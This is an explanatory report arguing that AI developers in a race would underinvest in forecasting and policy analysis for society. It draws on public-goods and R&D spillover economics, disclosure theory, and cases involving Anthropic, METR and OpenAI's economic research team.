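# Why racing AI developers would underinvest in forecasting and strategic analysis for society

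## What is the claim, and what would count as underinvestment?

AI developers, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, now use those systems to do part of their research. The same systems can weigh evidence, forecast events and compare policies. Suppose a developer has enough chips to run a thousand AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) for a month. It could use them all to improve its next model, or it could use them to work out how that model will affect jobs, national security and the standing of rival states, and give governments the answers in time to act on them. Several writers on AI policy have given reasons that together make an argument that developers racing each other would underinvest in the public's questions by assigning too few agents to them.

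The neglected work, which this report calls "strategic analysis for society", consists of forecasts, scenario studies, policy comparisons and warnings meant to inform public decisions, with AI doing much of the labour. People still did most of the work on the early examples. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, is a pilot forecast of what would follow if AI sped up AI research and development (R&D). *When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, contains a scenario study. As The Decoder summarised it, progress levels off in one scenario. In another, people keep control of direction while a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or more. In the last, AI systems improve themselves and only compute, the processing time available on chips, limits the pace. A policy comparison might estimate how a licensing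 rule and a liability rule would each affect employment and security. An energy ministry might receive a warning in spring that a model due in autumn can find flaws in the software that runs its power grid.

The case for wanting forecasting and strategic analysis is that AI could make events move too fast for institutions to keep up. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in under a decade, while people and institutions kept making decisions at roughly their old pace. If the years since 1925 had passed ten times as fast, they note, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. They think AI advisers could help by anticipating the effects of policy choices. For that to work, someone must have built the advisers and put them to use before the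 decision comes up.

### One pool of chips

A developer that wanted economic forecasts could always hire economists without taking much away from its model-builders. Automated AI research, in which AI systems design and run AI experiments, changes the trade-off because the developer can then turn compute directly into research labour. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic gave nine Claude agents an open-ended problem in AI safety and let them propose hypotheses, run experiments and share findings. Over 800 cumulative hours, and for about $18,000 in compute, they closed 97% of the performance gap that defined the task. Two human researchers closed 23% in a week. The agents cost about $22 an hour each, so running a thousand of them day and night for thirty days would cost roughly $16 million, if the price held for other kinds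 of work.

An agent-hour of that kind can go to research on training methods or on labour markets. Both uses draw on the same supply of GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour), so whoever allocates the chips decides which research happens. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, predicts in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) that choices about compute will increasingly determine how fast each application of AI progresses. Its *AI for AI for Epistemics* applies this idea to tools that help people find out what is true, and concludes that anyone willing to commit enough compute will be able to build strong versions quickly.

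So far, compute can only partly substitute for researchers. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude "led" about a quarter of the company's AI R&D work in September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). After about eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's data and staff, METR found that researchers there still used the models mainly as assistants (Diario Popular, *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*). It nonetheless estimated that development was running at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed around 80% of the speed-up to AI.

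In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that the existing data, mostly scores on capability tests, may not reflect automation in practice. They propose measures that include the capital share of AI R&D spending, which is the part spent on things like chips rather than people's pay. If that share rises, the choice about the thousand agents becomes less hypothetical.

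### Finnveden's two futures

In *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, August 2024), Lukas Finnveden writes that he can easily imagine the leading AI projects working continuously to make their systems strong forecasters and strategic analysts, and sharing those abilities with other key institutions. He can just as easily imagine them using their systems almost exclusively for other things, such as technical R&D.

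Finnveden does not say which of the two outcomes he expects. He says that his ability to picture both may only reflect his own ignorance, but he takes it as weak evidence that both are plausible and that people's actions could determine which one happens. He does not think neglect would be permanent, because a sufficiently capable general AI system should be easy to apply to forecasting later. He worries about a delay at the time when AI first becomes powerful enough to transform society and mistakes do the most damage. The essay describes the two outcomes and explains why it matters which one happens, but it gives no reason to expect underinvestment, so citing it as a prediction would be a mistake.

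Finnveden draws a distinction that helps explain why the second future might come about. He separates using AI to understand the world (forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy) from using it to build things (coding, AI R&D, robots). Building usually gives quicker and clearer feedback, and it is usually less political. A developer can test a change to its training code within days but must wait five years to score a five-year employment forecast. Finnveden uses the contrast to ask whether society could advance understanding ahead of building. It also matters to a manager dividing chips between teams of agents, who will soon see the building team's results but may wait years to learn whether the other team's work was any good. This application to managers extends Finnveden's point, and it is weaker for short-range forecasts, which can be scored quickly.

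### The argument, premise by premise

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to withhold from people who have not paid. A published forecast of job losses is close to a public good, because a second ministry can read it without leaving less for the first. A spillover is a benefit or harm that reaches someone other than the party that paid, and most of what a ministry gains from a free forecast is spillover. The opportunity cost of a resource is the value of its best other use. For the thousand agents, that use is probably a month of work on the next model. A race is a contest in which a developer's payoff depends on reaching some capability before its rivals do.

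Underinvestment means spending less than the social optimum, the level at which one more dollar of spending brings society as a whole exactly one dollar of benefit. Suppose, with invented figures, that analysis comes in blocks of $10 million, and that the first block brings society $50 million of benefit, the second $20 million and the third $6 million. Spending should stop at $20 million, because the third block costs more than it is worth. A developer that stops at $10 million is underinvesting, even if it spends more on such work than any other company. A few good publications therefore don't show that a developer invests enough, and a lack of them doesn't show underinvestment if further analysis would be worth little.

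No single paper appears to state the whole argument. Assembled from its parts, it runs as follows.

1. Strategic analysis for society earns the developer that produces it little revenue, compared with what the work is worth to everyone.
2. Some of the benefit goes to rivals, and some to regulators who may use it to restrain the developer that paid.
3. The work uses compute that the developer could spend on improving its own models.
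4. A race raises the cost of giving up that compute, because delay may let a rival arrive first.
5. No other force is large enough to offset these pressures. The candidates are reputation, regulation, government demand, the developer's own need for foresight, and supply by outsiders.

Therefore developers in a race would spend less on strategic analysis for society than the social optimum.

The revenue premise allows for some revenue, as long as the captured share, the fraction of the total benefit that returns to the developer that paid, is well below one. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, offers some support. It says companies may well build forecasting tools for financial trading by default, but there is much less commercial pressure to predict other things. It also considers the objection that good decision-making tools might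 arrive anyway as a by-product, since developers are already racing to build models that excel at complex reasoning. It replies that the tools could arrive too late to help with the most dangerous decisions. Forethought is less concerned about forecasting in particular, and thinks that appetite for investing in it probably already exists. The two views disagree less than they seem to, because a market for forecasting tools does not guarantee that anyone will use them on a labour ministry's problems.

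Even without the premise about rivals and regulators, a developer would have only a weak reason to pay for benefits that mostly go to others. The premise strengthens the argument because it means that publishing can leave the developer worse off than staying silent. It is necessary only for the claim that developers would avoid the work even when it cost them almost nothing.

The argument requires that compute have another valuable use, but this alone doesn't show that developers underinvest in analysis. If chips are scarce, they are scarce for society as well, and the social optimum already allows for that. The premise rules out the case in which analysis runs on idle machines, where a developer could justify it by capturing even a tiny share of the benefit. MacAskill and Moorhouse see a lot of contingency in which new projects get major investment inside AI labs. This supports the argument,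 since worthwhile projects can be passed over, but it also counts against any confident version of it, since persuading one executive might change the outcome.

The race premise must show that giving up compute hurts the developer more than it hurts society. That can happen when the developer counts losing its lead as a loss, while the public would get much the same model from a competitor a few weeks later. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a related mechanism for safety, in which actors who take shortcuts pull ahead and more conscientious ones lower their standards to keep up. It is reasonable to extend this to public analysis, but that requires evidence that spending a month on analysis would set a developer back noticeably. Without the race premise, the argument would still apply to AI developers, in the same way that it applies to any company whose research helps people who do not pay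 for it.

Most of the empirical disagreement is about the last premise. Defending it requires showing that the offsetting forces are too small even when combined. One of these forces, supply by outsiders, works differently from the rest. A regulator's demand raises what a developer spends, whereas a capable outside institute lowers what society needs the developer to spend. Finnveden's *Project ideas* (Forethought, January 2024) lists something like such an institute among its favourite proposals, an organisation that would start using AI to investigate important questions. If such bodies could do the work as well as the developers, a developer's low spending would be very weak evidence of underinvestment.

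### Too little, too secret, or about the wrong thing

A government that lacks the analysis it needs may be facing any of three failures, and they call for different remedies.

The argument concludes that too little analysis would get done. The failure it describes is that nobody ran the forecast, and the remedy is more money or compute. 80,000 Hours counts only a handful of projects building AI tools for better public decisions, while billions of dollars go into more capable agents. The contrast is striking, but comparing a niche with an industry doesn't show how much investment would be optimal.

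Secrecy is a different problem from underinvestment, because the knowledge already exists and more spending would not release it. Before METR published its November 2026 findings on the pace of development at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster, which would make the risks worse (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The premise about rivals would predict the commercial reason. If the safety reason is sound, full disclosure would not be best. Governments depend on what companies choose to release. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls those releases patchy and voluntary, and judges the available evidence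 insufficient for forecasting where automated AI research is heading.

Developers can also publish analysis of the wrong question. METR (2026) reviewed the AI R&D section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found its conclusion inadequately supported. Some of METR's objections were about quality, such as the sample size and framing of a survey on model use. METR also objected to the scope, because it thought the argument missed the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before fully automating it. That earlier period may matter most to a government deciding how soon to prepare, and spending more compute on the original question would not have covered it.

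Commercial incentives can produce the same mismatch on a larger scale. A developer might run hundreds of agents to forecast chip prices, customer demand and its competitors' release dates. This is private foresight, meaning analysis a company does for its own decisions and may keep to itself. All of it would count as "forecasting" in the company's budget, but the labour ministry would still have nothing it could use.

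## Who would pay for an analysis that everyone can use?

In an invented example, a developer could extend a study of AI's effect on jobs by one week for $1 million in compute. The extra week would be worth $500,000 to a labour ministry, $400,000 to a central bank and $300,000 to a federation of trade unions. All three can read the same study, so together they would gain $1.2 million, more than the week costs. But none of them would buy it alone, because each would gain less than $1 million.

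Paul Samuelson gave the general rule for such cases in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954). He was writing about public goods, or goods "which all enjoy in common" in the definition quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*. The lecture notes *Samuelson's rule for public goods* (2017) derive his condition for two people, by making one of them as well off as possible without letting the other fall below a set level of welfare. The result is

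MRS₁ + MRS₂ = MRT.

Each person's marginal rate of substitution (MRS) is the amount of private goods they would give up for one more unit of the public good. The marginal rate of transformation (MRT) is the amount of private goods the economy must give up to produce that unit. In dollars, the rule is to keep adding weeks of analysis until all the users together would pay only $1 million for the next one. For an ordinary private good, each buyer compares the price with their own benefit, and nobody has to add up benefits across buyers.

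Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, calls this the fundamental rule of benefit-cost analysis, but only where taxes don't distort people's choices. If taxes discourage some work or saving, raising a public dollar costs society more than a dollar, so the best amount of publicly funded analysis is usually somewhat smaller.

The rule describes the right amount but not how to reach it. Samuelson recalled in *Diagrammatic Exposition of a Theory of Public Expenditure* that his 1954 paper had also shown that no decentralised market or voting mechanism could attain the optimum. This is largely because users have a reason to hide what the good is worth to them. If the labour ministry expects the central bank to pay for the study, the ministry does best by claiming to have little use for it.

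### Why the developer can't simply sell it

A developer could keep the study behind a paywall and charge each reader, but this is harder to do with knowledge than with most products. Richard Nelson argued in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) that private firms would do too little basic science because the results were worth more to society than to the firm that paid for them. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave three reasons to expect underinvestment in research generally: research is risky, the firm can capture only part of its value, and information has increasing returns in use, meaning that a firm pays to produce it once and any number of people can then use it.

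Risk is probably the least important of these for AI developers. Arrow pointed out that insurers can't sensibly cover failed research, because doing so would weaken the incentive to succeed. He thought large corporations could partly avoid this problem by running many projects, each small relative to the company's revenue, and so in effect insuring themselves. The biggest AI developers fit that description, and a few failed forecasting projects would not endanger them.

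Capturing the value is much harder because the first customer for a report can copy it at almost no cost and pass it on, which destroys the seller's monopoly. Arrow thought legal protection could only partly help, since using information tends to reveal it and employees take what they know to their next job. For example, if a grid operator suddenly replaces one piece of control software after buying a confidential warning, other operators can guess what the warning was about.

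A buyer would also have trouble deciding what to pay because, as Arrow wrote of information, "its value for the purchaser is not known until he has the information". Suppose a developer offers an energy ministry a warning about its power grid for $2 million. Before paying, the ministry wants to know whether the threat is real and whether its engineers have already fixed it. The developer could answer by naming the vulnerable program, but it would then have given away most of what it was selling. If it refuses, the ministry has to guess whether the warning is worth the price.

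Arrow suggested that buyers might instead rely on the average value of similar information in the past. This works tolerably for a monthly inflation forecast, because the customer can check how accurate the last fifty were, but badly for a comparison of two ways to regulate AI. A government may need that comparison only once and can never properly check it, because it will adopt only one of the two. Arrow also expected buyers to undervalue information used mainly as an input to further research, because its value is more conjectural. Much policy analysis is like this. For example, a forecast of AI capabilities is used to forecast job losses, and that second forecast is used to set a training budget for people who have never heard of the first.

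AI could ease the inspection problem. A ministry might send its own AI agent to read the warning on a sealed computer. The agent would report only whether the warning was worth the price, and its memory would be deleted if the ministry declined to buy. Both sides would have to trust the computer, and the arrangement would not stop a ministry that bought the warning from passing it on.

Charging for information also excludes some people who would benefit from it. Suppose a report costs $2 million to produce and 100 companies would each pay $50,000 for it. The developer would earn $5 million, so it would write the report. But if thirty ministries in poor countries would each gain only $10,000 from the report, they won't buy it at that price, and society loses $300,000 of benefit that would have cost almost nothing to provide. Arrow therefore thought that a firm's success in capturing the value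 of its research led directly to underuse of the results. He concluded that the best allocation of resources to research would require funding from governments or other bodies that don't judge research by profit and loss.

### A worked example

An invented example shows how strongly a developer's spending depends on the share of the benefit it captures. Suppose that spending x million dollars on strategic analysis brings society a benefit of 20√x million dollars. Spending $1 million then yields $20 million of benefit, and spending $4 million yields $40 million, so returns diminish as spending grows.

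One more dollar of spending brings society 10/√x dollars of benefit, the derivative of 20√x. Spending is socially optimal when that benefit equals one dollar, at x = 100. Society then spends $100 million and receives $200 million in benefits, a net gain of $100 million.

If a single developer pays for the work and captures 10% of the benefit, it receives 2√x. Its gain from one more dollar is 1/√x, which falls to one dollar at x = 1, so it stops there. It has then spent $1 million and received $2 million, while society as a whole has received $20 million. The last dollar it spent brought society ten dollars of benefit. Stopping there is nevertheless in the developer's own interest, because spending the full $100 million would have returned only $20 million to it.

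If the developer captures a share s, it stops spending where 10s/√x = 1, so it spends x = 100s² million dollars. Doubling the share from 10% to 20% would raise its spending from $1 million to $4 million.

The square comes from the square root in the benefit function, and other rates of diminishing returns give other powers. Let the benefit be A·xᵃ, where A is a constant and a lies between 0 and 1. Society should spend until aA·xᵃ⁻¹ = 1, and the developer spends until s·aA·xᵃ⁻¹ = 1. Dividing the second condition by the first shows that the developer spends a fraction s^(1/(1−a)) of the social optimum. The table gives the developer's spending in millions of dollars, with A chosen for each value of a so that the optimum is 100.

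| Captured share | a = 1/4 (returns diminish fast) | a = 1/2 (the example above) | a = 3/4 (returns diminish slowly) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | 39.7 | 25 | 6.25 |
| 25% | 15.7 | 6.25 | 0.39 |
| 10% | 4.6 | 1 | 0.01 |

The shortfall is largest where returns diminish slowly. A developer with a 10% share cuts its spending until the last dollar is worth ten dollars to society. If returns diminish steeply, it reaches that point after a modest cut, but if they barely diminish, it has to cut almost all its spending. The size of the shortfall therefore depends a good deal on whether the tenth study of AI and employment is nearly as useful as the first, and a precise figure from the formula isn't reliable until someone has estimated this.

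Smooth curves also leave out studies that must be funded in full or not at all. If such a study costs $5 million and is worth $100 million to society, a developer that captures 10% of that value receives $10 million and will pay for the whole study. A low captured share is therefore not enough to cause underinvestment. As automated research makes analysis cheaper, developers should find more of these very valuable studies worth funding, although society should also want more analysis.

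### What ordinary R&D suggests

Nelson and Arrow wrote before economists had much data on this. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) described both papers as period pieces from a time when economists were only beginning to study how technology advances. Researchers have since estimated the gap between private and social returns to corporate R&D, which gives some idea of how much of the benefit from its R&D a company typically captures.

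One company's R&D affects other companies in two opposite ways, which makes the overall effect hard to measure. New knowledge helps companies that work on similar technology, while a better product takes customers away from companies that sell similar things. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the two effects using data on listed US companies. They measured how close two companies were in technology by the overlap in their patents, and how close they were in the market by the overlap in their sales. When two companies patent in the same fields but sell to different customers, one company's R&D affects the other mostly through shared knowledge. To estimate the causal effect of R&D, they used changes in federal and state tax incentives that made R&D cheaper for some companies than for others. They found that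 the gross social returns to R&D were at least twice the private returns.

Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019) repeated the exercise in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, using data up to 2015 on 1,985 companies, compared with 705 in the original study. They estimated a marginal social return of 58% and a marginal private return of 14%, which would imply that a company captures about a quarter of the return on its last dollar of R&D. In the worked example, a developer with that share would spend just under $6 million when the optimum was $100 million.

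The true gap may be smaller. In a working-paper version of *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018) reported that the link between technology spillovers and a company's market value shrank by two-thirds when they relied on the tax changes, though the effect on productivity remained. Companies also sell some of the knowledge that the standard method treats as leaking out for free. In *Measuring the Private and Social Returns to R&D*, Arqué-Castells and Spulber (2022) added data on voluntary technology transfers, such as licences, and found a narrower gap between social and private returns. According to the University of Groningen's 2022 summary of their work, which has the same title, gains from this trade explained about 10% of total revenue in their sample. Policy analysis has no comparable licensing market, so licensing may not narrow the gap much for an AI developer.

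Estimates of the social return to R&D vary widely. Clancy (2025), in *May 2025 Updates*, compares Jones and Summers' baseline average of 67% for all R&D with Fieldhouse and Mertens' 140–210% for non-defence government R&D, and notes that the two cover different kinds of spending. The Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026) cites estimates of £5 to £20 in social value for each £1 of R&D. These figures suggest that research is worth paying for, but they don't show how much of the value goes to whoever paid. Hall, Mairesse and Mohnen, in *Measuring the Returns to R&D*, reviewed the econometric literature and concluded that social returns exceed private ones but are often variable and imprecisely measured.

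This evidence applies only loosely to strategic analysis for society. The studies of corporate spillovers cover companies that patent inventions and sell products, and they detect spillovers through other companies' market value, patents and productivity. If a labour ministry designed a better training scheme after reading a forecast, the benefit would barely show up in such data. Inventions also tend to keep their value for years, whereas a warning about an autumn release is worth little by winter. And a policy study has almost no social return unless a public body acts on it. The R&D figures make it believable that whoever funds policy analysis captures much less than its full social return, but they don't show whether the share is 25% or 2%.

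Lucking and colleagues point out that companies would do too much R&D, as in an arms race, if the effect of taking rivals' customers outweighed the benefit of shared knowledge. They found the opposite on average across US companies. But AI developers compete hard for the same customers, so they may overinvest in parts of model development. They don't have the same private reason to overspend on a published jobs forecast, because it would take few customers from rivals.

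### Why five developers may do no more than one

Private contributors to a public good each give less when others give more, a problem that Bergstrom, Blume and Varian analysed in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (1986). Suppose that five developers each capture 10% of the benefit of whatever analysis exists, no matter who paid for it. Each wants total spending to reach $1 million but would not pay to raise it further. If one developer has already spent the $1 million, the other four spend nothing, so total spending is the same as if there were only one developer.

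Together the five capture half the benefit, so if they acted as one company they would spend $25 million (100 × 0.5² = 25). If they split that equally, each would pay $5 million and receive $10 million of benefit. All of them would be better off than when total spending is $1 million and each receives $2 million of benefit. *Public goods*, a textbook chapter, explains more generally that contributors would all gain if they raised their contributions at the same time. But if one of the five quietly stopped paying while the others continued, it would save $5 million and its benefit would fall only from $10 million to about $8.9 million, so an agreement would need some way to detect nonpayment.

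The offset is dollar for dollar because the example takes a simple form. In the more general theory, a contributor usually cuts back by less than others have added. Analyses are also less interchangeable than the example assumes. A government may want two independent forecasts of job losses because they might disagree, and a developer has data that its rivals lack on how people use its models. When each company's work adds something different, one company's spending does less to weaken the others' reason to contribute.

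### Forecasts that do find buyers

The claim that strategic analysis earns little revenue does not apply to all forecasting. Traders, insurers and companies pay for forecasts because the seller can keep out people who haven't paid. Investment firms buy economic forecasts, and insurers license models that estimate hurricane losses. A developer that could do this work better or more cheaply would find customers.

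A trader who buys a forecast is largely paying for a head start. A fund that learns of a coming drought a week early can buy wheat before the price rises. If the forecaster publishes the news, the price moves at once and the fund earns nothing. The seller therefore has a reason to limit how many people see the forecast. The price of a forecast can even exceed its value to society, because part of the fund's gain comes from the traders who sold it the wheat. A public flood warning is worth more the more people receive it, but sharing it that widely makes it hard to charge for.

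*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), identifies four markets from which AI companies hope to earn revenue: businesses, consumers, governments, and their own internal use of AI. Forecasts for traders and insurers belong to the business market, and forecasts of a developer's own sales count as internal use. If neither businesses nor the developer itself wants an analysis, and consumers won't pay for it, the only customer left is a government.

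Private customers would pay for at least part of the answer to some public questions. An insurer that covers cyberattacks would pay to know which systems next autumn's models could break into, because it could change its premiums before the claims arrived. A pension fund would pay for a forecast of which industries will shrink. Either could finance work that a ministry also needs, if the contract let the developer share it. But the fund and other investors would use the forecast to decide which shares to trade, so they have no use for a study of which towns will lose the most jobs or which retraining schemes would work there.

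Questions tend to have no private buyer when only a public body can act on the answer and the benefit is spread thinly across many people. Examples include how much warning a government would have before automated AI research outran its ability to oversee it, and which signs should lead rival states to slow down together. AI companies would pay for a comparison of licensing and liability rules because they have a lot of money at stake in the choice, but they would mostly want an analysis that helped them lobby. The market for forecasts of the worst outcomes is also weak, because a trader who correctly predicts a disaster that closes the exchanges can't collect the winnings.

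Tools can move between these uses more easily than reports can. An AI forecaster that a developer built for hedge funds could answer a labour ministry's questions for little more than the cost of running its agents. Forethought expects the market to produce valuable AI applications fairly soon after they become feasible. It thinks outside effort might therefore speed up the most lucrative ones by only a few weeks or months, but could speed up those with weaker incentives by many months or even years.

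Anthropic (2026) makes a similar point about other fields in *Focus areas for The Anthropic Institute*, the research agenda of its in-house group on AI's effects on society. It states that domains with large positive externalities (benefits that spill over to others) "receive less investment than their value warrants", and that markets steer improvements in AI models according to private return. Its examples are drug discovery and materials science, and it doesn't apply the point to forecasting or policy analysis. Extending it there is reasonable, because a company can patent a drug and sell it for years, whereas nobody can patent the finding that a region is about to lose a fifth of its office jobs. But a forecast costs far less to produce than a drug, so a forecaster who captured even a small share of its value could pay for quite a lot of forecasting.

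## What changes when the analysis helps rivals and regulators?

In the examples so far, a developer lost nothing when others used its analysis, but in a race their gain can be its loss. Suppose two developers have an equal chance of reaching some capability first, and being first is worth $10 billion. If one of them publishes a study that raises its rival's chance by a tenth of a percentage point and lowers its own by the same amount, the study costs it an expected $10 million on top of what it spent on compute.

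A developer's strategic analysis could help its rivals. A competitor can use a forecast of which office tasks AI will handle by next spring to decide which products to build, and it may learn which methods work from a study of how fast automated research is moving. Regulators could do more direct damage by using the analysis the developer funded as evidence against its own product. A labour ministry convinced by a forecast of job losses may propose a tax on the systems that cause them, and an energy ministry that learns what a model could do to its power grid may try to delay the release.

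### A captured share below zero

In the earlier worked example, spending x million dollars on analysis brought society 20√x million dollars of benefit, and a developer that captured 10% of that benefit spent $1 million. Suppose publishing also costs the developer 4% of the benefit in business lost to rivals and 7% in profit lost to new rules. Its net captured share is then 10% − 4% − 7% = −1%.

If the developer still spends $1 million, society gains $20 million, net of the developer's losses. The developer gains $2 million but loses $0.8 million to rivals and $1.4 million to the new rules, so it is $0.2 million worse off before paying for the compute. Spending more would deepen the loss, so it funds no analysis that it must publish. If its only losses were to rivals, its share of society's gain would be 6% and it would spend $360,000. If its only losses were from the new rules, its share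 would be 3% and it would spend $90,000.

When the developer's share of a study's value to society is low but positive, a government can get more analysis by paying for the compute, because the developer gains a little from every study and has no reason to refuse. When the share is negative, the developer would turn down even free compute. The government would also have to compensate it for the lost business and the resulting rules, which would be odd for a regulator. This also applies to studies that must be funded in full or not at all. With a share of −1%, the developer would lose $1 million by publishing a study worth $100 million to society, even if someone else paid for the work.

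These percentages are invented, and the real ones must vary a lot by subject. A flood forecast doesn't help AI rivals or give regulators a reason to restrict AI. A study of whether developers should be liable for damage their models do could lead to costly rules for the company that wrote it. A negative share is therefore most plausible for analysis of AI itself, which is also the subject where developers know the most that governments don't.

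### Doing the analysis without publishing it

A developer that can keep its results private avoids these losses. Suppose that six of its ten percentage points come from using the findings in its own planning, and the other four come from goodwill and sales after publication. For a private study, its captured share is 6%, so it spends $360,000. That study would be worth $12 million to society if published, but it is worth only $720,000 if kept private, all of which goes to the developer. Publishing would bring the developer 4% of the $12 million and cost it 11%, a net loss of $840,000, so the developer would keep the study private and a ministry could not tell that it had been done.

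The ministry might still learn something from the developer's silence. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed why an audience should treat silence as bad news. Suppose the ministry would score any finding from 0 to 100 by how well it reflects on the developer, with every score equally likely. The developer wants to look as good as possible to the ministry, and it can withhold a finding but can't falsify it.

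If developers always kept quiet, the ministry would assume an average score of 50, so any developer with a higher score would publish it. The ministry would then know that developers who kept quiet had scores below 50, and would assume an average of 25. Developers with scores above 25 would now do better to publish too. The same reasoning applies at 12.5 and so on, until only a developer with the worst possible score has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked perfectly for AI companies, a government would not need the power to demand their research, because it could infer the bad news from the lack of a report.

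Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) explained why companies can nevertheless withhold bad news. Outsiders may not know whether a company has any information, and a company with none usually can't prove it. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the developer has done the study. The ministry's estimate after silence is then about 33. Developers with no study stay silent, as do those with scores below 33, and together they make up half of all developers. Half of the silent developers have no study, so the ministry's best guess for them is 50. The other half have scores that average about 17. The average for the whole silent group is about 33, so a developer with a lower score gains by staying silent, because the ministry can't distinguish it from one that has no study.

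With these equally likely scores, a developer that has the finding with probability p stays silent about any score below 100√(1−p) / (1 + √(1−p)). This threshold is 33 at p = 75% and 17 at p = 96%. Automated AI research should raise p, because "we haven't studied that" is believable when the study would take a team of economists a year, and much less so when AI agents could do it overnight. But a developer that expects bad news can choose not to run the study, and then its claim not to have studied the question would be true.

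The loss a developer suffers by publishing can also stop the unravelling, as Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). Suppose that publishing any finding, good or bad, helps rivals enough that the developer loses the equivalent of 20 points. A developer with a score below 40 then stays silent, even if the ministry is certain that it has done the study. The ministry assumes an average score of 20 when a developer is silent, and publishing a score of 40 would also leave the developer with 20 after the loss. When the developer stays silent, the ministry can't tell whether the finding is mildly awkward or alarming.

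Two further assumptions made by Grossman and Milgrom fit AI forecasts badly. The first is that a buyer can check the facts a seller discloses, whereas a forecast depends on assumptions. A developer could have its agents forecast job losses under fifty sets of reasonable assumptions and give a labour ministry only the mildest result. Nothing in the report would be false, but the ministry would be misled unless it knew about the other forty-nine. The second is that the buyer knows which facts the seller would like to hide. A forecast that a model will replace half of all insurance clerks could alarm the ministry and delight investors, so a developer's silence about it is hard to interpret. A legal duty to report would avoid some of this guesswork, but only for the findings it covered.

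### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

OpenAI employs economists to study how AI affects work. In December 2025, Wired reported claims that the company had become reluctant to publish the economists' less welcome findings. The report relied on four unnamed sources, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*. The company was said to be guarded about estimates of how many jobs AI might replace, for example, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. This reluctance reportedly led at least two of the team's members to leave.

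One of them was Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025 and later joined METR. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). Chief economist Aaron Chatterji, who led the team, reported to chief global affairs officer Chris Lehane, whom Gizmodo describes as an expert in damage control.

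OpenAI denied suppressing research. Spokesperson Rob Friedlander said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that the team's rigorous analysis covered disruption as well as benefits. After Cunningham left, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon told staff that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects. He added that people expected the company "to take agency for the outcomes" because it was the leading one putting AI into the world. Kwon may have meant that OpenAI should help solve the problems it identifies, but a manager who wanted to discourage research that caused trouble for the company could have said the same thing.

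OpenAI has since published research on AI and jobs that doesn't fit a simple account of suppression. *Modeling an AI jobs transition*, released in April 2026, covers 921 occupations and 148 million US jobs, and identifies which roles face automation risk and which may grow, be reorganised or change little. In June the company launched a programme to support independent research on AI's economic effects, according to Republic World's *OpenAI Wants Economists to Study AI's Real Impact on Jobs and Businesses*. By August Chatterji was leading about a dozen people, hoped to hire more, and said that AI systems that improve themselves had quickly become an important topic for the team, according to Mint's *OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, highlights the skill set needed to work*.

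The published work still can't settle the dispute, because readers don't see what the company left out. In the April release, OpenAI stresses that early evidence doesn't show a simple pattern of displacement. *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026), also from OpenAI, covers a more cheerful subject, people using AI for tasks outside their usual occupation. OpenAI files both under "Global Affairs", the department that Lehane runs. OpenAI could have produced this record whether it published everything its economists found or held back the worst results. eWeek and Gizmodo don't name any study that OpenAI withheld, so outsiders can't judge whether reviewers blocked sound or weak research.

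Even if the sources are right, they describe secrecy rather than underinvestment, because the team had done the work. Secrecy could lead to underinvestment, since an economist who expects the company to block a study of job losses has less reason to begin one. But the reports don't show how often that happened.

### Why Miles Brundage left

Miles Brundage had raised the problem of publishing from inside OpenAI a year earlier. He was the company's senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He left in October 2024. *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* gives three reasons, which he found hard to rank. He had trouble publishing on everything he cared about because OpenAI had become so prominent and so many people reviewed its publications from different angles. He also wanted to be less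 biased, and he thought he had done much of what he had set out to do there.

Brundage thought it reasonable for companies to place some limits on what their researchers publish, and he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication review policy. He had already told OpenAI's executives and board much of what he thought the company should do to prepare. He thought he could do more from outside to help the rest of the world prepare, which included regulating OpenAI and other companies. His account supports the distinction between analysis for the developer's own use and analysis that governments can read, because OpenAI had paid him to advise its leaders but he still felt too constrained in what he could tell everyone else.

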